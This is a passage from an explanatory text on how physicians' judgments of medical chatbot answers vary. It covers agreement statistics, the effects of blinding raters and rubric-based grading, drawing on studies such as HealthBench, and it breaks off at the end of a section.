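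### Disagreement in 60,896 physician judgments

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest analysis of how physicians differ when they mark models' answers. In the HealthBench test, physicians judged whether answers met written criteria, yes or no. The analysis covers 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Physicians said yes 77.0% of the time and disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases.

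With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the marks breaks down as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician marked | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Physicians' overall severity therefore explains little of their disagreement. Removing the marks of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion matters more, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. But it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, so a criterion that many answers fail is not necessarily one that physicians disagree about.

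Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to individual physicians being inconsistent. That overstates the disagreement, because their statistical model has no term for the answer being graded. Some of the 81.8% must come from differences in answer quality that physicians agree on.

A rough calculation separates case-specific disagreement and inconsistency from agreed differences between answers. When two people each give a yes-or-no mark, the variance due to disagreement is half the disagreement rate. Here that is about 0.11, or about 62% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% due to overall severity leaves about 60% for case-specific disagreement and inconsistency, which is still by far the largest part. Agreed differences between answers account for about 22%.

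Missing information is the best clue to why clinicians disagree. In a separate exercise, physicians classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed (%) | Odds of disagreement, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2 | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4 | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0 | 2.55 |

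The 95% interval for the last figure is 2.13 to 3.06. The contrast likely arises because physicians can agree on how an answer should handle an unsettled medical question, but each has to imagine a patient's age or medication when it is missing. Removing the answer options from exam questions can create a similar problem, since raters may disagree about what the question means.

The kind of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty also explained very little, and no two of the 26 specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Disagreement was rare for answers that almost all physicians passed (1.9%) and common for answers with a pass rate below half (38.5%). Part of this pattern is inevitable, because the same marks determine both the pass rate and the disagreement.

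The length of an answer did not predict disagreement between physicians. Length may still have affected their ratings, because physicians who all gave extra credit to long answers would agree with one another.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the same physician would mark a case differently a second time. The analysis can't measure this because no physician in this dataset marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

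### Severity in a panel of two or three

A physician share of 2.4% matters in a small panel. A variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in physicians' pass rates. If those rates follow a bell curve, two physicians picked at random will differ by about 7 points on average, even when they mark equally good answers. Averaging over 186 physicians reduces the typical error to about half a point, compared with 4.6 points for two physicians and 3.8 for three.

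Averaging over HealthBench's 34 criteria hides further differences between physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's severity vary by criterion, about half of the 15.8% share previously attributed to the criterion moved to the new physician-by-criterion term. A physician may be strict about asking for more context but lenient about how an answer expresses uncertainty, and these tendencies can cancel out in an overall pass rate.

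In a study with only one measure, such as accuracy rated from 1 to 5, physicians' differences on individual criteria cannot cancel out. Adding half the criterion variance to the physician variance gives a standard deviation of nearly 14 points and an average gap of about 15 points between two physicians. This rough estimate is close to the 18-point gap between Afrasyab's two clinicians.

Raters have more to disagree about when they score overall accuracy on a 5-point scale than when they decide only whether an answer meets a particular criterion, as HealthBench physicians did. Raters using the scale must judge how serious each error is and where each of the scale's four boundaries lies. If many answers are near the cut-off for being counted as correct, a small difference in how strict raters are can have a large effect on the accuracy score.

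Training also affects how much raters differ. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that large testing organisations train and calibrate many raters, and that some research finds few large rater effects there. In a small or less well trained group, one unusual rater can change the result. Many studies of medical chatbots have only one or two raters, so a low average for severity among 186 physicians is weak evidence about the particular people those studies recruited.

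### Statistics for agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers that two raters mark the same way. It is easy to understand and worth reporting in any study, but it can be high by chance. If two raters each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters marked independently at their own pass rates. Afrasyab's clinicians agreed on 74% of answers. By chance, both would pass an answer 0.52 × 0.70 = 36.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.48 × 0.30 = 14.4% of the time, so $P_e$ is 50.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508), or 0.47.

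A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than expected by chance. Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" depend on somewhat arbitrary boundaries, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*.

Cohen's kappa suits two raters and unordered categories, such as yes and no. For more than two raters, researchers can use a version called Fleiss' kappa or average the kappas for each pair. Either way, a single number can hide large differences between pairs. Afrasyab, a physician, also marked the 50 answers. The three pairs of raters had kappas of 0.88, 0.59 and 0.47, and Fleiss' kappa for all three raters was 0.64.

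On a rating scale, ordinary kappa treats 4 against 5 as no better than 1 against 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements larger penalties:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ab}\,O_{ab}}{\sum w_{ab}\,E_{ab}}$$

$O_{ab}$ is the observed share of answers that get score $a$ from one rater and $b$ from the other, $E_{ab}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ab}$ is the penalty. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the scores, so a four-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the distance squared, so it counts 16 times as much. Weighted kappa suits two raters who use an ordered scale.

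Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha accepts any number of raters, any type of scale and missing marks, so it is useful when each rater sees only some of the answers. However, it does not separate systematic bias from random error, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. In *Too Late to Prune*, alpha was close to zero because the four raters differed so much in severity, although the correlations between their team scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.55.

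The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance that comes from differences between the answers, and there are two common versions for scores from the same set of raters:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

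The consistency version of the intraclass correlation ignores differences in how severely raters grade, while the absolute version counts them as disagreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency value well above the absolute one is a sign of systematic differences between raters.

An intraclass correlation measures how well raters agree, so it cannot be compared directly with the share of variance that comes from the raters. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast the 2.4% of variance that came from physicians in their study with an intraclass correlation of 0.43 between clinicians who used rating scales in another study. The difference between these numbers does not show whether rating scales make severity more or less important.

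The choice of statistic can greatly affect how much two raters appear to agree. In an invented example, rater A scores four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and rater B scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Statistic | When it fits | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any marks, alongside another statistic | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories without an order | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | Two raters, ordered scale | 0.33 |
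| Weighted kappa, quadratic | Two raters, ordered scale, large gaps especially serious | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, numerical version | Any number of raters, some marks missing | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute | Numerical scores whose exact level matters | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | Numerical scores used only for comparison | 1.00 |

The raters put the answers in the same order but give every answer a different score. The consistency figure of 1.00 is reasonable for ranking models that both raters mark. It is misleading when the scores are converted to accuracy, because with a cut-off of 4, rater A reports 50% and rater B reports 25%.

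### Equal agreement, different kappas

Kappa also depends on how many answers are correct. The table shows two invented sets of 100 answers, each with 92% agreement.

| | Mostly correct answers | Evenly divided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark correct | 90 | 46 |
| Both raters mark wrong | 2 | 46 |
| Only rater A marks correct | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B marks correct | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy reported by each rater | 94% | 50% |
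| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the set of mostly correct answers, each rater passes 94%, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%. The raters agree on 92%, which is 3.3 points above chance out of a possible 11.3, so kappa is 0.29. In the evenly divided set, the same 92% agreement is 42 points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.84. Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem, with values of 0.29 and 0.84.

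Kappa can be negative when agreement is high. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an example with 90% agreement and a kappa of −0.05. Weighting doesn't prevent this if nearly all the scores are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11.

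Real clinical judgments can also combine high agreement with a low kappa. Kowalska and colleagues report that two veterinary eye specialists agreed on 88% of dogs' left eyes but had a kappa of only 0.18, because almost all the eyes were in one category. When the researchers changed the data to make the two categories about equally common while keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who marked answers agreed 84.1% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.61.

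As models improve and most of their answers are correct, kappa can therefore fall even if raters are just as careful. A common remedy is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For yes-or-no marks it is

$$\text{PABAK} = 2P_o - 1$$

PABAK is 0.84 for both sets in the table. It suits yes-or-no marks when nearly all of them fall in one category, but it adds no information beyond percent agreement. Kowalska and colleagues recommend using it to help interpret kappa, not as a replacement for kappa.

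The low kappa in the set of mostly correct answers is also informative, because each rater marked six answers wrong but they agreed on only two of them. That disagreement is a concern for anyone trying to identify dangerous answers, though it may not matter to someone who wants only the accuracy figure, since both raters reported 94%.

Afrasyab's two clinicians had a higher kappa, 0.47, but the accuracy figures from their grades differed by 18 points. No agreement statistic shows how much an accuracy figure depends on who graded the answers, so papers should also report accuracy for each rater.

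### Kappas that cannot exist

Cohen's kappa cannot be lower than −1, so readers can spot some faulty values without seeing the data. In their breast reconstruction study, Tabrisi and colleagues report a "Cohen's kappa" of −73.428 for which answer was easiest to understand, −22.342 for which one belonged in a patient brochure, and −6.125 for which was most problematic.

A kappa of −73.428 is mathematically impossible. Even if the surgeons never agreed, it would require chance agreement of 98.7%. Chance agreement can be that high only if both raters put almost every answer in the same category, and then they would agree nearly all the time.

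The kappa values reported by Tabrisi and colleagues show other signs of error. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but eight surgeons make 28 pairs. *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment*, a study of workplace assessments, explains that researchers with more than two raters have to calculate kappa for each pair and average the results. Tabrisi and colleagues give one value per question and do not mention averaging. Even an average could not fall below −1. They also give the value for informativeness as −0.125 in the text and −0.128 in a table.

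One possible explanation is that the researchers reported a different statistic under the wrong name. Cronbach's alpha and the intraclass correlation for an average of several raters have no lower limit, and can be hugely negative when answers differ very little compared with the error. The published figures are not enough to confirm this.

The mistake also casts doubt on the kappa of 0.96 for accuracy, which the paper's abstract calls strong agreement. That value is possible, but it is not good evidence of agreement because it comes from the same analysis as the impossible values. The surgeons may well have agreed about accuracy anyway.

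### Raters can agree and be wrong

Even a correct agreement statistic measures only how well raters agree with one another. Shankar and Bangdiwala call this reliability and distinguish it from validity, which is agreement with a trusted standard. For open-ended medical answers, the raters' own judgment is often the only such standard.

Suppose that every answer either rater marked wrong in the earlier example of 100 mostly correct answers really was wrong. Rater A found six errors, and rater B found two of those six. If rater B also found a third of all the errors, then the six that B found are a third of the total, which is 18. The raters found only ten different errors between them, so eight of the 90 answers that both marked correct would be wrong. True accuracy would be 82%, although both raters reported 94% and agreed on 92 of the 100 answers.

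That calculation assumes the raters miss errors independently of each other. If some errors are hard for everyone to notice, the true number is probably higher. If both raters miss exactly the same errors, perhaps because they learned the same outdated treatment, they will agree on every answer and kappa will be 1.

Agreement can also come from a shared bias. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how supervisors assess nurses, cites a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well but were lenient and showed halo effects. A grader's consistency with itself doesn't show that its verdicts are right either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of model graders, notes that a grader would reproduce its own verdicts perfectly if it always preferred the answer in first position.

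Afrasyab's panel shows how easily a small study could miss differences between clinicians. Afrasyab passed 54% of the 50 answers and the stricter clinician passed 52%. They agreed on 47 of the answers, with a kappa of 0.88. If they had been the only raters, the study would have reported excellent agreement and an accuracy of about 53%, and readers could not have told from its statistics that another independent clinician would pass 70% of the same answers.

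## Blinding raters to the source of an answer

Raters may mark the same words differently if they know a chatbot wrote them. Blinding means hiding such information from raters. Afrasyab did this by withholding the models' names from the clinicians.

Researchers can hide from raters whether a person or a model wrote an answer, which model wrote it, how other raters marked it, and what the study is trying to find out. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, three blood cancer specialists marked answers from five models. They knew that every answer came from AI, but the researchers had removed the model names and put all the texts in the same font and layout. No rater reported recognising a model.

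Hiding the purpose of a study is harder, because it can mean misleading the raters. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told 30 experienced cardiologists that they were comparing twelve trainees, when five were early-career cardiologists and seven were language models from 2024. By contrast, Blankson (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, recruited physicians with an email saying that the study compared doctors with AI, so the raters knew that some of the anonymous answers came from AI.

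Many papers don't state whether raters were blinded. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies in which people judged models' output. Raters were blinded in 41 and unblinded in 20, and 80 studies did not report either way.

### A blinded workflow

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions*, describe their procedure unusually clearly. In February 2026, they put 20 questions to five chatbots (Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max, ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2), then prepared the 100 answers for rating as follows:

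1. They exported each answer immediately and removed branding and interface data.
2. They gave each answer a random code, so that its label did not show which answers came from the same chatbot.
3. They kept the five answers to each question together but shuffled their order. No chatbot always came first, and a rater who became stricter over time would have been about equally strict with all five.
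4. Two clinicians rated the answers offline and independently. They saw only the question and the answer.
5. The researchers calculated agreement before the clinicians resolved their differences. Agreement calculated afterwards would have been close to perfect whatever the original marks were.

The intraclass correlation was 0.91 for the main quality score. But the clinicians rated the quality of patient information and did not formally check the facts, so this figure doesn't measure how well they would agree on accuracy. Random codes also don't hide writing style, so a rater who sees the same headings and phrases in question after question may work out which answers came from the same source.

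### The same text under different labels

The cleanest way to measure the effect of knowing the source is to change the label and keep the text the same. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, did this in two experiments with members of the public. Each participant read four short exchanges between a patient and an adviser. The researchers attributed the advice to a doctor, AI, or a doctor working with AI. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted all of the advice, and a physician had edited it.

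In the first experiment, with 1,050 people, those who saw the doctor label rated the advice as more reliable than those who saw the AI label, by 0.28 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.43). At that difference, a random person from the doctor-label group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group about 58% of the time. Adding a doctor to the AI label didn't help, since advice with the combined label was rated 0.29 standard deviations below advice with the doctor label. A second experiment, with 1,230 people in the UK, gave similar results. The labels didn't change how easy people found the advice to understand.

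An effect this small can still matter for an accuracy score. If marks follow a bell curve and 70% of answers reach the cut-off, lowering every mark by 0.28 standard deviations reduces that share to about 60%. For single marks, the shift in standard deviations would probably be smaller, because the 0.28 figure is based on averages of four ratings per person, which have less random variation.

Clinicians vary in how they react to source labels. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher on a 7-point scale when it carried a radiologist's name, about half the 1.00-point difference between their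 ratings of correct and incorrect advice. Among the other physicians, the label made a difference of 0.22 points, which was not statistically significant.

Two of the four questions behind that rating were about whether participants trusted the source and would consult it again. The 0.53 points therefore partly measure what radiologists think of AI in general, and the effect on a mark for the text alone could be smaller. A similar experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice, but physicians rated it higher when it was labeled as coming from AI. Clinicians can be much harsher when they are judging a colleague who relies on AI, though that is a rating of a person and not of an answer. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, an experiment by Yang, Dai and colleagues,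 276 clinicians gave such a physician 3.79 out of 7 for clinical skill, compared with 5.93 for one who didn't use AI.

Some experiments vary both the source label and the true author, which shows what scores an unblinded comparison would have produced. The table gives mean trust scores from *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025).

| True author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
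|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

When the label was the same, participants trusted the model's text more by 0.22 to 0.25 points. Accurate labels would have hidden about half of this advantage by reducing the gap to 0.11 points (3.67 versus 3.78).

These experiments measured trust or perceived quality. None measured how a label changes the share of free-text answers clinicians mark correct, so the size of that effect is still unknown.

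### Blinded comparisons of models and doctors

Ayers and colleagues published the best-known blinded comparison in 2023. According to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, they compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions from Reddit with the answers physicians had posted there. Licensed health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Blankson's 52 physicians also judged answers to questions from Reddit, and they preferred GPT-4's answer to the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons (78.7%).

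Both results depend on the human answers being forum replies. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT with physicians at an advisory service, using questions about drug treatment that health professionals had sent to the service. The physicians did better, and factual errors were three to eight times as common in ChatGPT's answers. Blinding raters makes a comparison fairer, but quick forum replies still don't represent what doctors know.

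*Assessing ChatGPT vs. evidence-based online responses for polycystic ovary syndrome self-management* (Graca, Dallaway and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's answers to 12 questions with human answers from a patient website based on clinical guidelines. In a survey between September 2024 and February 2025, 43 professionals from 14 countries rated both sets of answers without knowing the source of each. They rated GPT-4o higher on 11 of the 12 questions, by an average of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

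The scale combines accuracy with completeness, so that large difference in scores isn't necessarily a large difference in accuracy. A score of 0 means harmful, 1 means inaccurate, and 2, 3 and 4 all mean accurate, with decreasing need for clarification. GPT-4o's median score was 3 on every question, and the website's was at least 2 on 11 of them. If 2 or higher counted as accurate, nearly all the answers from both sources would pass by their median score. Raters disagreed, though, and on six questions at least a quarter of them scored the website's answer as inaccurate or harmful, even though the researchers had chosen it as the gold standard.

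*A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* (Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues, 2026) tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 that could consult a Japanese guideline on cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Five cardiologists wrote competing answers to 71 questions. Raters saw each pair of answers in random order, labeled "Answer A" and "Answer B". Ten non-specialist physicians preferred the model's answer 81.1% of the time, and three other cardiologists preferred it 83.6% of the time. The three cardiologists also gave the model's answers a median accuracy score of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the human answers.

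But the two kinds of answer looked very different. The model used a bulleted or numbered list in 60 of its 71 answers and the cardiologists in only 3. Someone with no medical knowledge who picked whichever answer had a list, and tossed a coin when both or neither did, would choose the model about 90% of the time. The raters may well have had better reasons, but we can't tell from their preferences. Fujiki and colleagues acknowledge that layout may have influenced the raters and that some may have guessed which answer came from AI.

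### Scoring guesses about the source

Researchers can check blinding by asking raters to guess who wrote each answer. The share of correct guesses can be misleading, because if three quarters of the answers come from models, a rater who always says "AI" is right 75% of the time without being able to tell the difference. A safer check is to compare how often raters say "human" for human answers and for model answers. If the two rates are equal, the guesses do not distinguish between the two sources.

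In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) gave eight urologists 60 research abstracts. Fifteen were the published versions, and three models each wrote 15 more in April 2026.

| Author of the abstract | Judged human (%) | Gap from human-written abstracts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.2 | 19.2 |

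Although the urologists identified only 49.3% of the AI abstracts correctly, they had some ability to tell AI abstracts from human ones, because they called 62.4% of the human abstracts human and only 50.7% of the AI ones. If every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for that 12-point gap would run from about 2 to 22 points, but the true uncertainty is larger because the same eight people made all the judgements. They could barely distinguish Claude's abstracts from human ones. GPT-5.5's abstracts may have been easier to identify because they contained about twice as many numbers as the others.

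Raters could also answer "unsure", and did so 14 times out of 480. Hack and colleagues excluded these answers, but counting them as wrong lowers each accuracy figure by only one or two points. Excluding them would matter more if there were more of them, because raters who skip hard cases look more accurate. Raters' confidence did not predict their accuracy.

Abstracts have a fixed structure that hides much of a writer's style, so raters may find it easier to guess the source of longer or freer texts. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, surgeons correctly identified 92% of human texts and 73% of AI texts. They judged the other 27% of AI texts to be human, a rate 65 points lower than for human texts. However, all of them thought a person had written the GPT-4 text.

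### What a wrong guess does to the marks

Raters who can't identify the source of an answer may still be influenced by who they think wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 psychologists and psychotherapists to rate newspaper advice on mental health, some by experts and some by a GPT-4 chatbot. The raters guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Yet they rated scientific quality at 3.75 out of 5 for texts they attributed to an expert and 2.93 for texts they attributed to AI.

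Nobody assigned the beliefs at random, so this 0.82-point difference does not measure the effect of a label. A clinician may decide that a machine wrote a text because the text seems poor. *When ELIZA meets therapists* reports the same pattern. Participants gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's responses that they attributed to a therapist, and the lowest to therapists' responses that they attributed to ChatGPT.

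Suspicion biases a comparison only to the extent that it falls more often on one source. Write $d$ for the marks an answer loses when a rater suspects AI, and $s_M$ and $s_H$ for the shares of model and human answers that raters suspect. The comparison then shifts against the model by

$$d\,(s_M - s_H)$$

If the guesses are no better than chance, the two shares are equal and the bias is zero, although the suspicions still add random error. With a penalty of 0.82, the 19-percentage-point gap for GPT-5.5 would lower the model's score by about 0.16 points on a 5-point scale, and the 65-percentage-point gap for the surgical reviews would lower it by 0.53. These are probably overestimates, since part of the 0.82 reflects the poor opinion that prompted the guess. A study should therefore report what raters guessed as well as whether they were blinded.

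### Rewriting answers to hide the source

Researchers can make the source harder to guess by making the answers more alike. The smallest change is to delete phrases that identify the author. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* removed statements such as "I am an online chatbot". In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) controlled length by asking ChatGPT for about as many words as the human answer had. Franke Föyen and colleagues removed bullet points.

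Cicek and colleagues went further and asked a cardiologist to edit the models' answers to match the physicians' style without changing the clinical content. ChatGPT's edited answers scored 87.4 out of 120, compared with 80.7 for the early-career cardiologists, so models can do well without their usual layout. But the researchers could not rule out that the editing had changed the tone or emphasis.

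Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, put answers from GPT-4o, o1, OpenEvidence and a human researcher into a common layout, length and style. Five physicians then rated the human answers higher for reliability and clarity, although overall scores did not differ significantly. The forum studies found the reverse. The difference may be partly due to the common format, and partly to the human answers being written after a search of the medical literature for each question. The same physicians gave similar scores when they knew they were using a model, but they were rating different questions in conversations they had run themselves, so this is weak evidence that knowing the source makes no difference.

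When answers are rewritten to hide their source, raters no longer mark what the model wrote. Shortening a 400-word answer to 150 words means deciding which claims to drop. Dropping a false claim raises the model's accuracy score, and dropping a necessary warning lowers it. Patients will also read the original, with its lists and its length, so a study of advice to patients that removes these features doesn't assess the answer as patients will see it.

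Blinding removes much less useful content from answers to exam questions. If a question asks only for the most likely diagnosis, researchers can show raters the diagnosis without the explanation. This removes nearly all the clues about style but nothing that the answer key covers. For longer answers, researchers could have raters mark a sample in both its original and edited forms to measure how much the editing changes the marks.

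### Showing raters the answer key

Researchers who blind raters also have to decide whether to show them the answer key. The clinicians in the varicose veins study had no key. A key helps raters working outside their specialty and gives all raters the same facts to mark against. But it can also anchor them, so they start from its answer and look for reasons to agree with it.

The closest evidence comes from the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which two of the eight suggested diagnoses were wrong. Among radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. Overall, radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%, whether the suggestions were labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Some would have made the same mistakes unprompted, but the experiment can't show how many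 because no group worked without suggestions. Reading an X-ray is also a different task from marking text.

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions and a model answers all five correctly. Raters who accept the wrong key half the time will lower the model's accuracy by 2.5 points. Without the key, the same raters might make even more mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, so hiding it is not always better. They could instead mark each answer before seeing the key and again afterwards. If a mark changes, either the rater lacked a fact or the key needs checking.

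Raters can also check answers against the evidence behind the answer key. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, blinded clinicians could check each summary against the full simulated patient record. For an exam question, the equivalent would be the relevant guideline passage, which would let a rater accept a correct answer missing from the key.

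## Replacing one overall rating with yes-or-no criteria

A rater who scores an answer's accuracy out of 5 has to find the errors, weigh them and choose a number all at once. A rubric separates these tasks. Someone first lists specific criteria, such as "recommends a beta blocker", and often gives the most important ones more points. The rater then marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula adds up the points.

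*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes one way to write such a list. A clinician writes criteria that each make a single claim about the ideal answer, and weights them from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician looks for missing criteria, wrong weights and claims that are hard to defend medically. Three language models also mark the answers. If at least two of them disagree with the clinician about a criterion, the clinician looks at it again and makes the final decision.

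### One answer marked both ways

Suppose the woman with subacute thyroiditis from the first section asks how to treat it, and a model answers:

> Take ibuprofen for the pain and propranolol for the palpitations. Carbimazole will bring your thyroid hormone down. The condition usually gets better by itself within a few months.

The carbimazole is a mistake because it stops the thyroid from making new hormone, but in this disease an inflamed gland is leaking hormone it has already made. The answer also leaves out follow-up blood tests, which matter because the thyroid can become underactive later.

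One rater might give this answer 4 out of 5 because most of it is right. Another might give it 2 because the patient would take a useless drug that can have serious side effects. If scores of 4 or higher count as correct, whether this answer is marked correct depends on who rates it.

A rubric for the same question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an anti-inflammatory painkiller | 5 | Yes |
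| Recommends a beta blocker for the palpitations | 3 | Yes |
| Explains that the condition usually resolves by itself | 2 | Yes |
| Advises repeat thyroid blood tests | 3 | No |
| Recommends a drug that blocks hormone production | −5 | Yes |

The answer earns 5 + 3 + 2 − 5 = 5 of a possible 13 points, or 38%. The two raters would probably agree on every mark, but only because the rubric's author has already decided how serious the carbimazole mistake is. The score would be 62% if the author had deducted 2 points for it, and 77% if the author hadn't thought of it.

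Turning a rubric score into an accuracy figure also requires a rule for which scores count as correct. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models on five medical tests, shows how much that rule can matter. In one of the tests, PhysicianBench, models carry out tasks in simulated patient records, and a model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. The ten models that ranked highest overall passed 86% of the checkpoints but only 50% of the cases.

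### Google's adaptive criteria

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes Google's version of the method, which the company tested on questions about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The researchers started with criteria that needed a written comment or a score on a Likert scale (an ordered scale such as 1 to 5), then rewrote them step by step as yes-or-no questions, which they call Precise Boolean rubrics.

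The new lists were too long for people to realistically complete for every answer. The researchers removed the criteria that didn't apply to a given answer and called the result an Adaptive Precise Boolean rubric. In one version, three medical experts voted on whether each criterion was relevant. In the other, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified each criterion as relevant or not, given the question and the answer. Its classifications were 77% accurate on average, measured against the experts' majority vote.

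Experts and non-experts then rated answers. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was significantly higher with yes-or-no criteria than with Likert scales, and the shortened lists kept this advantage. Raters needed about half as much time with the shortened lists as with Likert scales.

Using Gemini to choose the criteria improved agreement between raters by the same amount, even though about a quarter of its choices were wrong. High agreement doesn't show that the criteria are complete, because two raters using the same incomplete list can agree perfectly.

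If the filter reads an answer that never mentions kidney function, it might mark a criterion on that topic as irrelevant, even though a rater should notice the omission. Two models' answers to the same question could also be graded on different criteria, which would make their scores harder to compare.

### Marking sentence by sentence

Another way to divide up an answer is to rate each sentence separately. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with rating whole answers, using 100 real patient questions, each with one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians rated the 300 answers, with three rating each one. They scored on a 5-point scale how far they agreed that the text was correct, relevant and informative about risks.

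For sentence-level rating, the physicians saw up to six randomly chosen sentences from each answer, one at a time and in context. The researchers reduced the ratings to three categories (agree, neutral and disagree). They also combined them into yes-or-no verdicts on whole answers, marking an answer incorrect if any sentence was incorrect. The table shows agreement as Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters guessing at random would use every category equally often. The ranges cover both ways of handling the sentence ratings.

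| Quality rated | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Information about risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Rating each sentence separately probably helps with correctness because a false claim is usually in one sentence. It probably helps less with relevance, which depends on how the sentences work together, or with noticing a missing warning, since there is no sentence to rate.

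Rating six sentences from an answer took an average of 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Bologna and colleagues suggest rating only three sentences, since the results correlated above 0.8 with those from six. This may be good enough for comparing models, but it makes a strict accuracy figure too high. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of six will include it 75% of the time, and a random sample of three only 38%.

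The two methods also ranked the sources differently.

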